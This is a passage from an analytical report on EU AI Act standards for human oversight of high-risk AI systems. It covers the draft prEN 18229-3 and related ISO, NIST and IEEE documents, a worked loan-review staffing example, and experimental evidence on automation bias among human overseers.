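The court also held that the presumption does not bind a national court deciding, under ordinary sales law, whether goods were fit for their purpose. By analogy, a company that followed a cited AI standard might still lose a private lawsuit over the same system.

The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, March 2024), arose when two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing copyright. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards have legal effects and form part of EU law.

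Corporate Europe Observatory relied on both rulings in its complaint to the Ombudsman, and argued that the drafting should be open too. The European Commission replied that following a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the standard is cited in the Official Journal, so a draft has no legal effects and is not yet EU law. It said the same of minutes and experts' contributions. It also said it must refuse requests for such documents because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

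This reading of the rulings is hard to fault, since both concerned finished standards with published references, but it is less convincing as an account of what drafts do. Nannini, Smith and colleagues write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that providers of AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, currently have to work from the Act, the draft standards and their own judgement. Yet the paper could describe most of the drafts only in outline, because the wording was confidential until public enquiry. A company with an expert in the working group can therefore find out well before its competitors what a future presumption of conformity is likely to require.

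By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when it was cited on 14 October 2026, and the Commission must now disclose it on request. It does not have to disclose the draft oversight standard, which DIN sells.

### What the Commission can check and replace

After *James Elliott*, the Commission tightened its procedures. It revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and began citing standards in the Official Journal's series for legislation instead of its series for communications.

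The Commission has decided to review AI standards with its own staff rather than outside consultants, mainly in its AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre. In a rehearsal in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Nannini and colleagues add that the Commission intends to assess drafts before public enquiry, when changes are still fairly easy to make.

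Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. This is awkward for oversight because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and any pass mark for effectiveness, such as the share of planted errors that operators must catch, comes close to interpreting that requirement. Drafters who take the checklist literally may prefer to describe a process without setting a pass mark.

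The Commission can reject a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard matches the law and the drafters followed the procedure. Only the European Parliament and member states can object after a standard is cited, so a trade union or a rejected job applicant would have to persuade one of them to do so. The outcome of an objection matters most for biometrics, because if the citation were restricted, providers would again need an outside assessor for the restricted part.

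Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications itself, subject to two conditions. The first is that it has requested a standard and something has gone wrong:

- the standards bodies refused the request;
- they missed the deadline;
- their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns; or
- their standards do not comply with the request.

The second condition is that no cited standard covers the requirement and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period. For human oversight, the first condition is met because the August 2025 deadline has passed. Whether the second is met is debatable while a draft standard is still in development. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to use the power, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

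Common specifications would bind providers more tightly than standards. Both give the same presumption of conformity, but a provider that departs from common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, while Article 40 contains no such requirement for standards. Common specifications would also be temporary, because the Commission has to repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

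### One standard refused and one cited

The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, the duty to run a quality management system, partly because of its concept of risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while ISO and IEC start from an organisation's objectives. If a firm's diagnostic software fails slightly more often for a small group of patients, the harm to them counts under the Act whatever the firm's objectives are, but how much it counts under the ISO/IEC definition depends on those objectives. A conscientious firm might give the harm the same weight under either definition, but an auditor couldn't rely on the firm to do so.

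The Commission cited JTC 21's own standard, EN 18286, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that compares it with ISO/IEC 42001, so companies that already use the international standard can reuse some of their work.

CEN-CENELEC link EN 18286 to Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must contain, including a compliance strategy, test procedures, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and a clear division of responsibilities. The draft's headings largely follow this list. EN 18286 does not give a presumption of conformity with Article 14. The oversight measures that ANEC mentions in CEN-CENELEC's announcement don't change this, because even flawless procedures do not create a presumption that a person can oversee the product.

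It is slightly unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers even Article 17. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Section 2 ends at Article 15, and Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17, and the July amendment added a passage to Article 40(2) that mentions both sections, but that passage concerns future standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a sector law. An authority is unlikely to punish a company for relying on EN 18286, but an opponent in court could argue that the presumption does not cover Article 17.

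### Force without citation

ISO, IEEE and NIST documents can bind a company without any decision by the Commission, most simply through a contract. If a bank requires the supplier of its credit-scoring tool to follow an ISO guide on oversight, every "should" in the guide can become an obligation, and the bank can claim damages or end the contract if the supplier ignores it.

The AI Act encourages firms to draw on standards in their contracts. Under the amended Article 25(4), a provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components must agree in writing on the information, access and help the provider needs, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Standards are an obvious place to look for that, and Article 50, on labelling AI-generated content, states that technical standards may reflect the state of the art.

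Public buyers have similar influence. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement lets them refer to standards in a tender, but they normally have to add the words "or equivalent". A bidder can then offer a different solution if it can prove that the solution is as good. Article 40 similarly puts the burden of proof on those who don't follow the standard.

Companies seek certification because customers expect it. ISO does not issue certificates, so private firms audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which suits auditing because it contains requirements. NIST's framework offers outcomes to aim for and has no official certificate. IEEE runs its own certification programme for AI ethics, CertifAIEd. Demand for certificates can arise before a standard is published. iTeh Standards' page for EN 18286 carried sponsored listings for certification firms while still showing the standard as "Not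 Published". An ordinary certificate may win a contract, but it does not replace a notified body's assessment where the Act requires one.

American states can go further and write the documents into law. Colorado came close with its 2024 AI Act, which would have required risk management programmes aligned with NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* or ISO/IEC 42001, according to the legal news site LawFuel. The Act also contained a rebuttable presumption for companies that followed either document, which made it the nearest American equivalent to Article 40.

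Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) lists the presumption and the compulsory risk programmes among the provisions removed. The new law focuses on transparency and record-keeping for automated tools that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or healthcare. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, its main duties start on 1 January 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

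Even the new law is unsettled. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier Act. The attorney general held his proposed rules open for a hearing on 26 October, and business groups urged him to revisit them, partly because the timetable was tight, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

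Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care. That seems plausible, since a company under investigation would rather cite a NIST document than its own internal memo. But without the presumption, following the document is only one piece of evidence of reasonable care.

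Texas has kept a link of this kind in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and prohibits certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. Texas companies don't have to use NIST's profile, but one that ignores it may be unable to use the defence. The 2025 text is very probably still in force, because the Texas legislature holds no regular session in even-numbered years, but a company relying on the defence should check for later court orders.

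### When "voluntary" is accurate

An ISO guide or NIST's framework is voluntary when no customer, tender or law refers to it, and a company can then ignore it without penalty. A supplier must follow the same document if it has signed a contract that requires it.

Following a cited European standard is voluntary for the provider of a system such as hiring software, but "voluntary" overstates how much choice the provider has. A provider that uses another method has to prove compliance without the standard, which is hardest where the legal text is vaguest. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is vague, so more companies will probably follow an oversight standard than a standard on a subject where they can easily prove compliance by themselves. A biometric provider has even less freedom, because it loses the right to assess itself if it uses its own method.

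The draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, is still fully voluntary under the AI Act, because following it does not give a provider a presumption of conformity.

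## What the standards ask of human overseers

The AI Act places no duty on the person who oversees a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to choose those people and support them. A loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading it breaks neither article, although the employer may be in breach. Standards therefore affect overseers indirectly, through the screens, instructions and training that companies give them.

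### The duties in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the article as it has stood since July 2026. Under its fourth paragraph, a provider must supply its system in such a way that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
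- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An inspector can check the last two abilities largely by operating the controls. The other three are mental and much harder to inspect. Providers also have some discretion, because they must enable all five only "as appropriate and proportionate".

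Article 14 of the EU AI Act only requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrical engineering association, describes a stronger duty, listing "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure. A warning in the manual might satisfy the Act's wording, but an overseer who knows about the tendency can still give in to it.

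A provider can build oversight measures into the product, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly check of refused applications. It can also do both. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits it cannot override and should respond to its operator (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

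Article 14 specifies the number of overseers for only one use, remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a camera at a stadium gate matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, two qualified stewards must each confirm the match before the stadium turns the visitor away. EU or national lawmakers can lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to someone's detention, so the exception covers some of the cases where a second check would be most valuable.

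The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A deployer must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

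Neither article limits the number of cases per overseer or the length of a shift. Enough time for each case arguably counts as "support", but a deployer could dispute that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) turns Article 14 into a checklist and finds that the list could be extended indefinitely. It could include, for example, specific skills that overseers need or a maximum time they should work without a break. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat such a check. A standard could settle some of these points, so the wording of the European draft matters a great deal.

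### What the headings of the European draft show

DIN sells the clauses of prEN 18229-3 but publishes the table of contents for free. The headings in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show which subjects the drafters covered, but not whether a clause uses "shall" or "should", or whether it sets a number.

Headings can also mislead. CEN's sister draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, sets requirements under the heading "General principles for logging capabilities". One is that the system shall be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. Another is that, if a harm would be irreversible, logs must be kept until somebody can identify the harm and trace its cause.

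The main clause of the oversight draft takes up roughly 13 of its about 29 pages. The clause begins with risk management, where the headings include the identification of risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, the selection of measures and the review of oversight assignments.

An override is useful only if the overseer can notice a problem, understand it and act before the harm happens. If this takes a trained operator 40 seconds, an override could work for a loan application but not for a robot arm swinging towards a worker. The heading "Reaction timeframe" leaves open whether the draft sets reaction times, requires providers to measure them or only recommends thinking about them.

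One heading in the draft, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", concerns systems that act faster than anyone can intervene. Article 14 contains no general exemption for such systems, although it requires built-in measures only when they are technically feasible. Judging by the heading alone, the draft's clause could let a provider rely on fixed limits and later review, or it could require the provider to slow the system down.

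The phrase "overload and conflict" is just as open to interpretation. Overload would ordinarily mean more cases or alarms than the overseers can handle. Conflict could mean contradictory alarms, a disagreement between two overseers, or a clash between oversight and their other work.

The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In ordinary terms, retrospective review means checking outputs afterwards, such as a sample of last week's decisions. Alert-triggered intervention means people step in when the system or another tool flags something. Continuous monitoring means somebody watches while the system runs. The contents page doesn't show when a provider may choose one measure over another, or whether it must combine them.

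The choice between real-time and retrospective oversight may matter more than anything else in the document. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind, because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. Retrospective review can find a pattern of wrongly refused benefits, but by then some claimants may have missed their rent. Retrospective review can still count as oversight under Article 14, which requires people to be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use but does not require anyone to approve each output in advance. However, it would be hard to call such review effective where the harm is immediate and permanent.

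**Measures left to deployers.** Three headings deal with measures left to deployers. One covers the conditions and documentation for these measures, one is titled "Limitations on residual risk", and one covers specifications for notifications that the deployer sets up. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has taken its precautions. The drafters may have capped the risk that a provider can leave for its customers' staff to handle, or they may only require the provider to describe it. A cap would do far more to stop providers from shipping a poorly designed product and relying on a warning in the manual.

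The draft has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. Testing goes beyond Article 14's wording, at least as a subject. A test might count how many planted errors overseers accept, but the heading doesn't specify a method or a pass mark. The draft's text on automation bias takes up less than a page, since the next topic, tools and training to help overseers interpret outputs, starts on the same page.

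The draft names four intervention functions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three terms come from Article 14, and in lending they would ordinarily mean different things. A loan officer disregards a credit score by deciding without it, overrides a refusal by approving the loan, and reverses a decision by undoing it after it has taken effect. A product might offer an override button but no way to reopen a file it closed yesterday. Listing the functions under separate headings at least makes such an omission easier to spot.

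The headings on biometric identification are more specific, covering the technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, the review process and its interface, the independence of manual reviewers, documentation and reviewers' competency. A clause on independence makes sense because Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer before giving their own. The logging draft has a matching heading on the people involved in review.

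Competency appears in no other heading. In February 2026, when oversight, logging and transparency were still in one draft, VDE expected the standard to cover what instructions for use should contain, including the competence a deployer's overseers need. The new draft may well cover competence under its headings on training material or instructions for use. JTC 21 has already finished a competence standard for a different occupation, AI ethicists. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as EN 18274:2026.

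### How the documents from ISO, NIST and IEEE compare

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is the most detailed international text on the mechanics of oversight. It describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and accept and carry out the controller's instructions. Engineers provide *control points*, such as a switch or a software function, through which the controller acts. The specification also covers handing over control, which takes time and can go wrong if either side is uncertain about what is happening.

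TS 8200 does not require a human controller. It defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent", and the human figure in one of its diagrams need not represent a person, according to a note. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so a plant whose AI system is controlled only by another computer could be controllable under TS 8200 and still fail Article 14.

The specification's idea of safety also fits machinery better than decisions about people. It defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. In one example, an AI system blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted that the applicant won't repay. The specification classes this as a failure to operate as intended, which does not in itself mean that the system is in an unsafe state. But JTC 21's logging draft defines harm to include interference with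 fundamental rights, including economic interference. If the prediction was wrong because the system discriminated against the applicant, the refusal would be a harm under the European definition, even if the software was running smoothly.

TS 8200 acknowledges that control has limits. Designers of a deep-learning system can't list every state it might enter, because they can't determine all its possible outputs in advance. Some side effects are also irreversible, so a stop function may halt a machine without undoing the damage it has already done.

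The introduction to TS 8200 presents it mainly as guidance, but one clause is headed "Requirements on controllability of AI systems". A buyer who wants to put the specification into a contract should therefore name the clauses the supplier has to meet.

ISO/IEC DIS 42105 is closer to the European draft in subject, but it contains only guidance, so a company can't fail an audit against it. ISO/IEC equates human oversight with human control and monitoring in the scope statement, and the guidance applies throughout a system's life cycle. SC 42's planned standard on human-machine teaming, ISO/IEC 25880, would cover how organisations put such teams into practice, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

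ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that provide or use AI, so a lender could seek certification even if it bought its software. The standard requires an organisation to run a management system and to compare its safeguards with a list in an annex, which includes documented processes for responsible use. The organisation can omit a listed safeguard if it justifies doing so. The accompanying guidance mentions human reviewers with authority to override outputs as one way to put responsible use into practice. A certificate therefore shows that an auditor found a working management system, but the auditor may not have watched an overseer at work.

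Several outcomes in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* concern oversight. Organisations document the oversight process, define who is responsible for it, and assess whether operators are proficient. They also assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. This last outcome resembles Article 14's stop function but puts more weight on the organisation, because a stop function is of little use unless people know who may use it. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds automation bias and over-reliance to the risks organisations should consider.

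IEEE's two relevant standards contain requirements, but companies choose whether to adopt them. IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets graded levels for different audiences, including users, accident investigators and the general public. At a low level, users get documentation of how the system will behave. At a higher level, they can ask the system to explain what it has just done. An assessor can check which level a product reaches, whereas Article 14's phrase "correctly interpret" provides no such scale. However, the standard measures only the system's explanation, which users may still misunderstand.

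IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design, which means designing systems to limit harm when they fail. It is more relevant to Article 14's requirement that a system can be halted in a safe state than to whether an overseer will recognise a bad recommendation. A drone can land when it loses its signal, but a safe state is harder to define for a credit system, since halting it leaves applicants without an answer.

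| Document | What it covers on oversight | Requirements or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Oversight measures, automation bias, intervention functions, biometric review | Both; the headings don't show which clauses are which |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105 (draft) | Human control and monitoring | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Observing a system, taking control of it and testing that control | Mainly guidance, with one clause headed as requirements |
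| ISO/IEC 25880 (planned) | Human-machine teams in organisations | Both planned |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management processes for responsible use | Requirements for the management system; guidance on human review |
| NIST *AI Risk Management Framework* | Responsibilities, operators' proficiency, deactivation | Voluntary outcomes |
| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for users and others | Requirements |
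| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | Requirements |

None of the published documents in the table sets a general limit on how many cases one overseer may handle. The omission is understandable, since a radiologist and a content moderator work at very different speeds, but this limit is one of the first things a manager has to decide.

### A lender with two overseers

Suppose a lender buys a system that decides 600 loan applications a day. Two overseers each have seven hours a day for review and need three minutes per case. Together they can review 280 cases, so the other 320 decisions go out without review. Reviewing all 600 would take 30 hours and require five overseers. If the two tried to review every case, they would have 84 seconds for each.

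AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) points out, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply. They don't require a person to check every loan, and 280 reviews may be enough if the lender chooses the right ones. (Data protection law separately gives many people a right to human intervention when a machine alone has made an important decision about them.)

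A random sample is the simplest choice. If the system wrongly refuses 12 applicants a day, a random sample of 280 of the 600 cases will include between five and six of them on average. The other wrongly refused applicants get no review, however skilled the overseers are.

The lender could have the overseers read refusals first. If the system refuses 210 applications, reviewing them takes 630 minutes and leaves time for 70 approvals. Every refused applicant then gets a human review. But the overseers see fewer than one in five approvals, and an approval can also do harm if the borrower can't afford the loan.

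Alerts are more efficient if they flag the right cases. Suppose the system normally flags 200 applications a day, which leaves the overseers time to review 80 others. One Monday, a fault in the income data raises the number of alerts to 400 a day. The overseers fall behind by 120 cases a day, and by Friday evening 600 flagged applications are waiting. The lender can either hold those decisions and annoy its customers or release them unreviewed.

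These choices relate to several of the draft's headings. The table divides them between the two companies based on Articles 14 and 26 and how lending works, but the draft's clauses may divide some differently.

| Draft heading | Choices for the provider | Choices for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Whether the system can hold a decision for review | How long applicants wait |
| Overload and conflict | Whether the system warns of a backlog | When to add staff or reduce the flow |
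| Retrospective review measures | What the system records for later checks | Which past decisions to check, and how many |
| Alert-triggered intervention measures | What triggers an alert, and whether customers can change it | Who handles alerts, and in what order |
| Conditions for deployer-implemented measures and documentation | Which measures to leave to the lender | How to staff them |
| Testing for automation bias | How to test the product with people | Whether to repeat the test with its own staff |
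| Reverse | Whether users can reopen a closed decision | When to reopen one and contact the applicant |

The lender probably can't use the heading on technical infeasibility as an excuse, because a loan decision can wait for a person. The obstacle is the cost of paying reviewers. Continuous monitoring could show the overseers that refusals had suddenly doubled, but it wouldn't give them time to read the files.

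A standard has limited influence over that wage bill, since the European Commission asked for standards on risks from a system's design and development. BSI describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a staffing ratio for lenders. The provider could still state in its instructions how many cases it assumes one overseer will review. The European Commission's *Article 13* already requires instructions to describe the oversight measures, but a provider may hesitate to tell customers that its product needs five overseers when a competitor's manual gives no number.

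Even a clear instruction might not settle what the lender must do. Article 26 obliges the lender to follow the instructions but also preserves its freedom to organise its own resources. Reviewing every refusal before sending it is an oversight measure, so the lender would have to follow an instruction to do that. An instruction to employ five people looks more like interference with how the lender organises its resources, and a court might side with the lender if the lender could achieve the same result with better tools.

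The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that deployers of credit-rating systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment has to cover how often the lender will use the system and which oversight measures it has adopted, so the lender would have to report both its 600 daily decisions and its two-person arrangement. Banks that comply with the governance rules in EU financial services law count as having met Article 26's duty to monitor the system, but they must still assign competent overseers and support them.

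The lender's decision has little effect on the provider's legal position. If another lender bought the same system, hired five overseers and had a person review every application, the provider's claim to follow the standard would be equally good for both customers.

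## Whether oversight designed to a standard works

Suppose the lender does hire five overseers, so that somebody spends three minutes on every application. The 12 people the system wrongly refuses each day now get a human review, but the review helps them only if the overseer notices the mistake. A standard can require a clear screen, training material and an override button, but the evidence so far on whether people who have all three catch errors is not very encouraging.

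Doubts about human oversight predate the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen had people make decisions from a defendant's pretrial file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green argued that people mostly can't do the job oversight policies give them, so the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

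Some later work accepts much of this and tries to add other checks around the individual reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes three layers of oversight and applies them to a hiring system that transcribes what applicants say and rates them. The main risk is that the system makes more transcription mistakes with some applicants than with others. A recruiter in the first layer can ignore the rating and judge the applicant independently. Staff in the second layer watch the system as a whole and can switch the rating off, and a compliance layer can do the same and suggest fixes. This makes sense, because a recruiter who sees one garbled transcript may blame the microphone, while somebody who sees hundreds may notice that most come from people with the same accent. However, the design still depends on people in every layer noticing problems.

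### Checklists and tests with overseers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two ways to check oversight. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether certain things exist, such as a stop button or a training course. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override accurately. For the lender, the two might look like this:

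| Requirement | What a checklist can confirm | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Overseers received a warning | How many wrong refusals they accept |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Overseers completed a course | Whether they can pick out the applications it handles badly |
| Ability to override | The button works | Whether they override wrong decisions and leave correct ones alone |
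| Ability to stop the system | The system halts safely | How long overseers take to stop it after a fault |

Checklists are cheap and familiar to auditors from other kinds of product regulation, but they prove only that a company took a step, not that it had any effect. Tests can prove the effect, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. A company may also have to repeat the tests when it updates the system or changes its staff.

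*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that testers must measure both how well people catch AI errors and how well they leave correct output alone. If an AI makes 100 loan decisions and gets ten wrong, an overseer who rejects them all catches all ten errors but also rejects 90 good decisions. An overseer who accepts them all is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. A standard with a pass mark only for caught errors would favour the first overseer, and one with a pass mark only for overall accuracy would favour the second.

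Tests also have to be fairly long. Suppose an overseer must catch 90% of deliberately planted errors to pass, and the tester plants ten. An overseer who normally catches 70% has about a 15% chance of passing by luck. With 50 planted errors, that chance drops below one in a thousand. But only about 2% of the lender's applications end in a wrongful refusal, so a realistic test with 50 errors would need 2,500 files, or 125 hours of reading. The tester could plant errors more densely, but overseers who see one every few minutes are probably more alert than they would be in their normal work.

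For some errors, testers have no agreed correct answer to mark an overseer against. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier give an example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair if the provider has set its threshold at 80%. The employer may still judge that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. A tester therefore can't easily mark an overseer wrong for accepting that shortlist.

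*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests combining the methods, for instance by adding a test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result even when oversight is poor. If the lender has the certificates and a working button, it passes every item, and nothing prompts a test. It would be safer to base the decision to test on the possible harm, or to test some companies at random.

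### Writing the research into a standard

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will read it as a duty to put a notice in the manual. They think that because the article demands *effective* oversight, providers should have to do more and take measures that make automation bias less likely. But providers control only some of the causes of this bias, mainly the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, accountability and the working environment.

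Automation bias is also hard to prove after something has gone wrong. One bad decision rarely shows it, since an overseer can accept a wrong output for many reasons. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions and records of the oversight, including when people made each decision. At the lender, a run of 200 approvals at six seconds each would be strong evidence that no one had read the files carefully.

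They propose that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with what is known about its causes and remedies. A standard could contain a checklist verified by psychologists, or it could require companies to test their own oversight arrangements. They call testing a possible "gold standard" but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to have "little appetite" for imposing its cost on every high-risk system. prEN 18229-3 has a heading on such testing, which suggests that its drafters may have been more willing to require it than predicted.

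A standard that referred to current research would not be tied to what psychologists knew in a particular year. But auditors would have to check systems against findings that keep changing and don't all support the same measures. People sometimes trust an algorithm too little, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*, and measures against automation bias can make that worse. A dated list of tested measures, revised by the committee every few years, would be less elegant but much easier to audit.

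### Experiments on training, overrides and screens

**Training.** *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Half could consult sound recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice did not lower scores in the three cases without errors, the gap in the other three was about twice as large.

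NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI, although using it was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so the loss might have been worse without the course. Still, the trial shows that a training certificate is poor evidence that an overseer will catch errors.

Professional experience seems to help more, but not enough. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. By this measure, a deployer that assigns only senior staff to oversight would catch many more errors but still miss more than half of them.

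**Information and the power to override.** *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the largest experiment that bears directly on Article 14. The Joint Research Centre ran it in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose between job or loan applicants in 12 pairs. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

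The third group had much of what Article 14 requires. The researchers told them that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate, showed them how it weighted each characteristic, and left them free to choose the applicant it didn't recommend. They followed its advice as much as the second group followed the fair AI's advice. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, but those with the discriminatory AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians.

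Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, a pattern Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Money may partly explain why participants went along with a biased AI, because they earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. In later interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. A warning about automation bias would do little to help overseers who understand the AI's bias and have a reason to go along with it.

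The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's public account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and expresses the hope that the findings will inform standards. The findings suggest, for example, that a provider should give criteria for overriding the system as well as a button for doing it.

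The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. A standard can address this quite easily by requiring that rejecting an output takes no more steps than accepting it.

For standards writers, the best result on screen design comes from a second trial with AI-trained physicians. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, asked 72 of them to assess six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. The advice again contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy score and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points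 higher on reasoning than the physicians who saw only the advice. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to large.

Three other language models produced the traffic light's ratings, so part of the improvement came from a second automated check. A physician who trusts a green light is no better off if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. The trial also tested both cues together, so nobody knows which one helped.

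The order in which information appears also matters. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, a researcher reports that people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Requiring providers to offer a mode that hides the recommendation at first would take little software work, though it would take more of the overseers' time.

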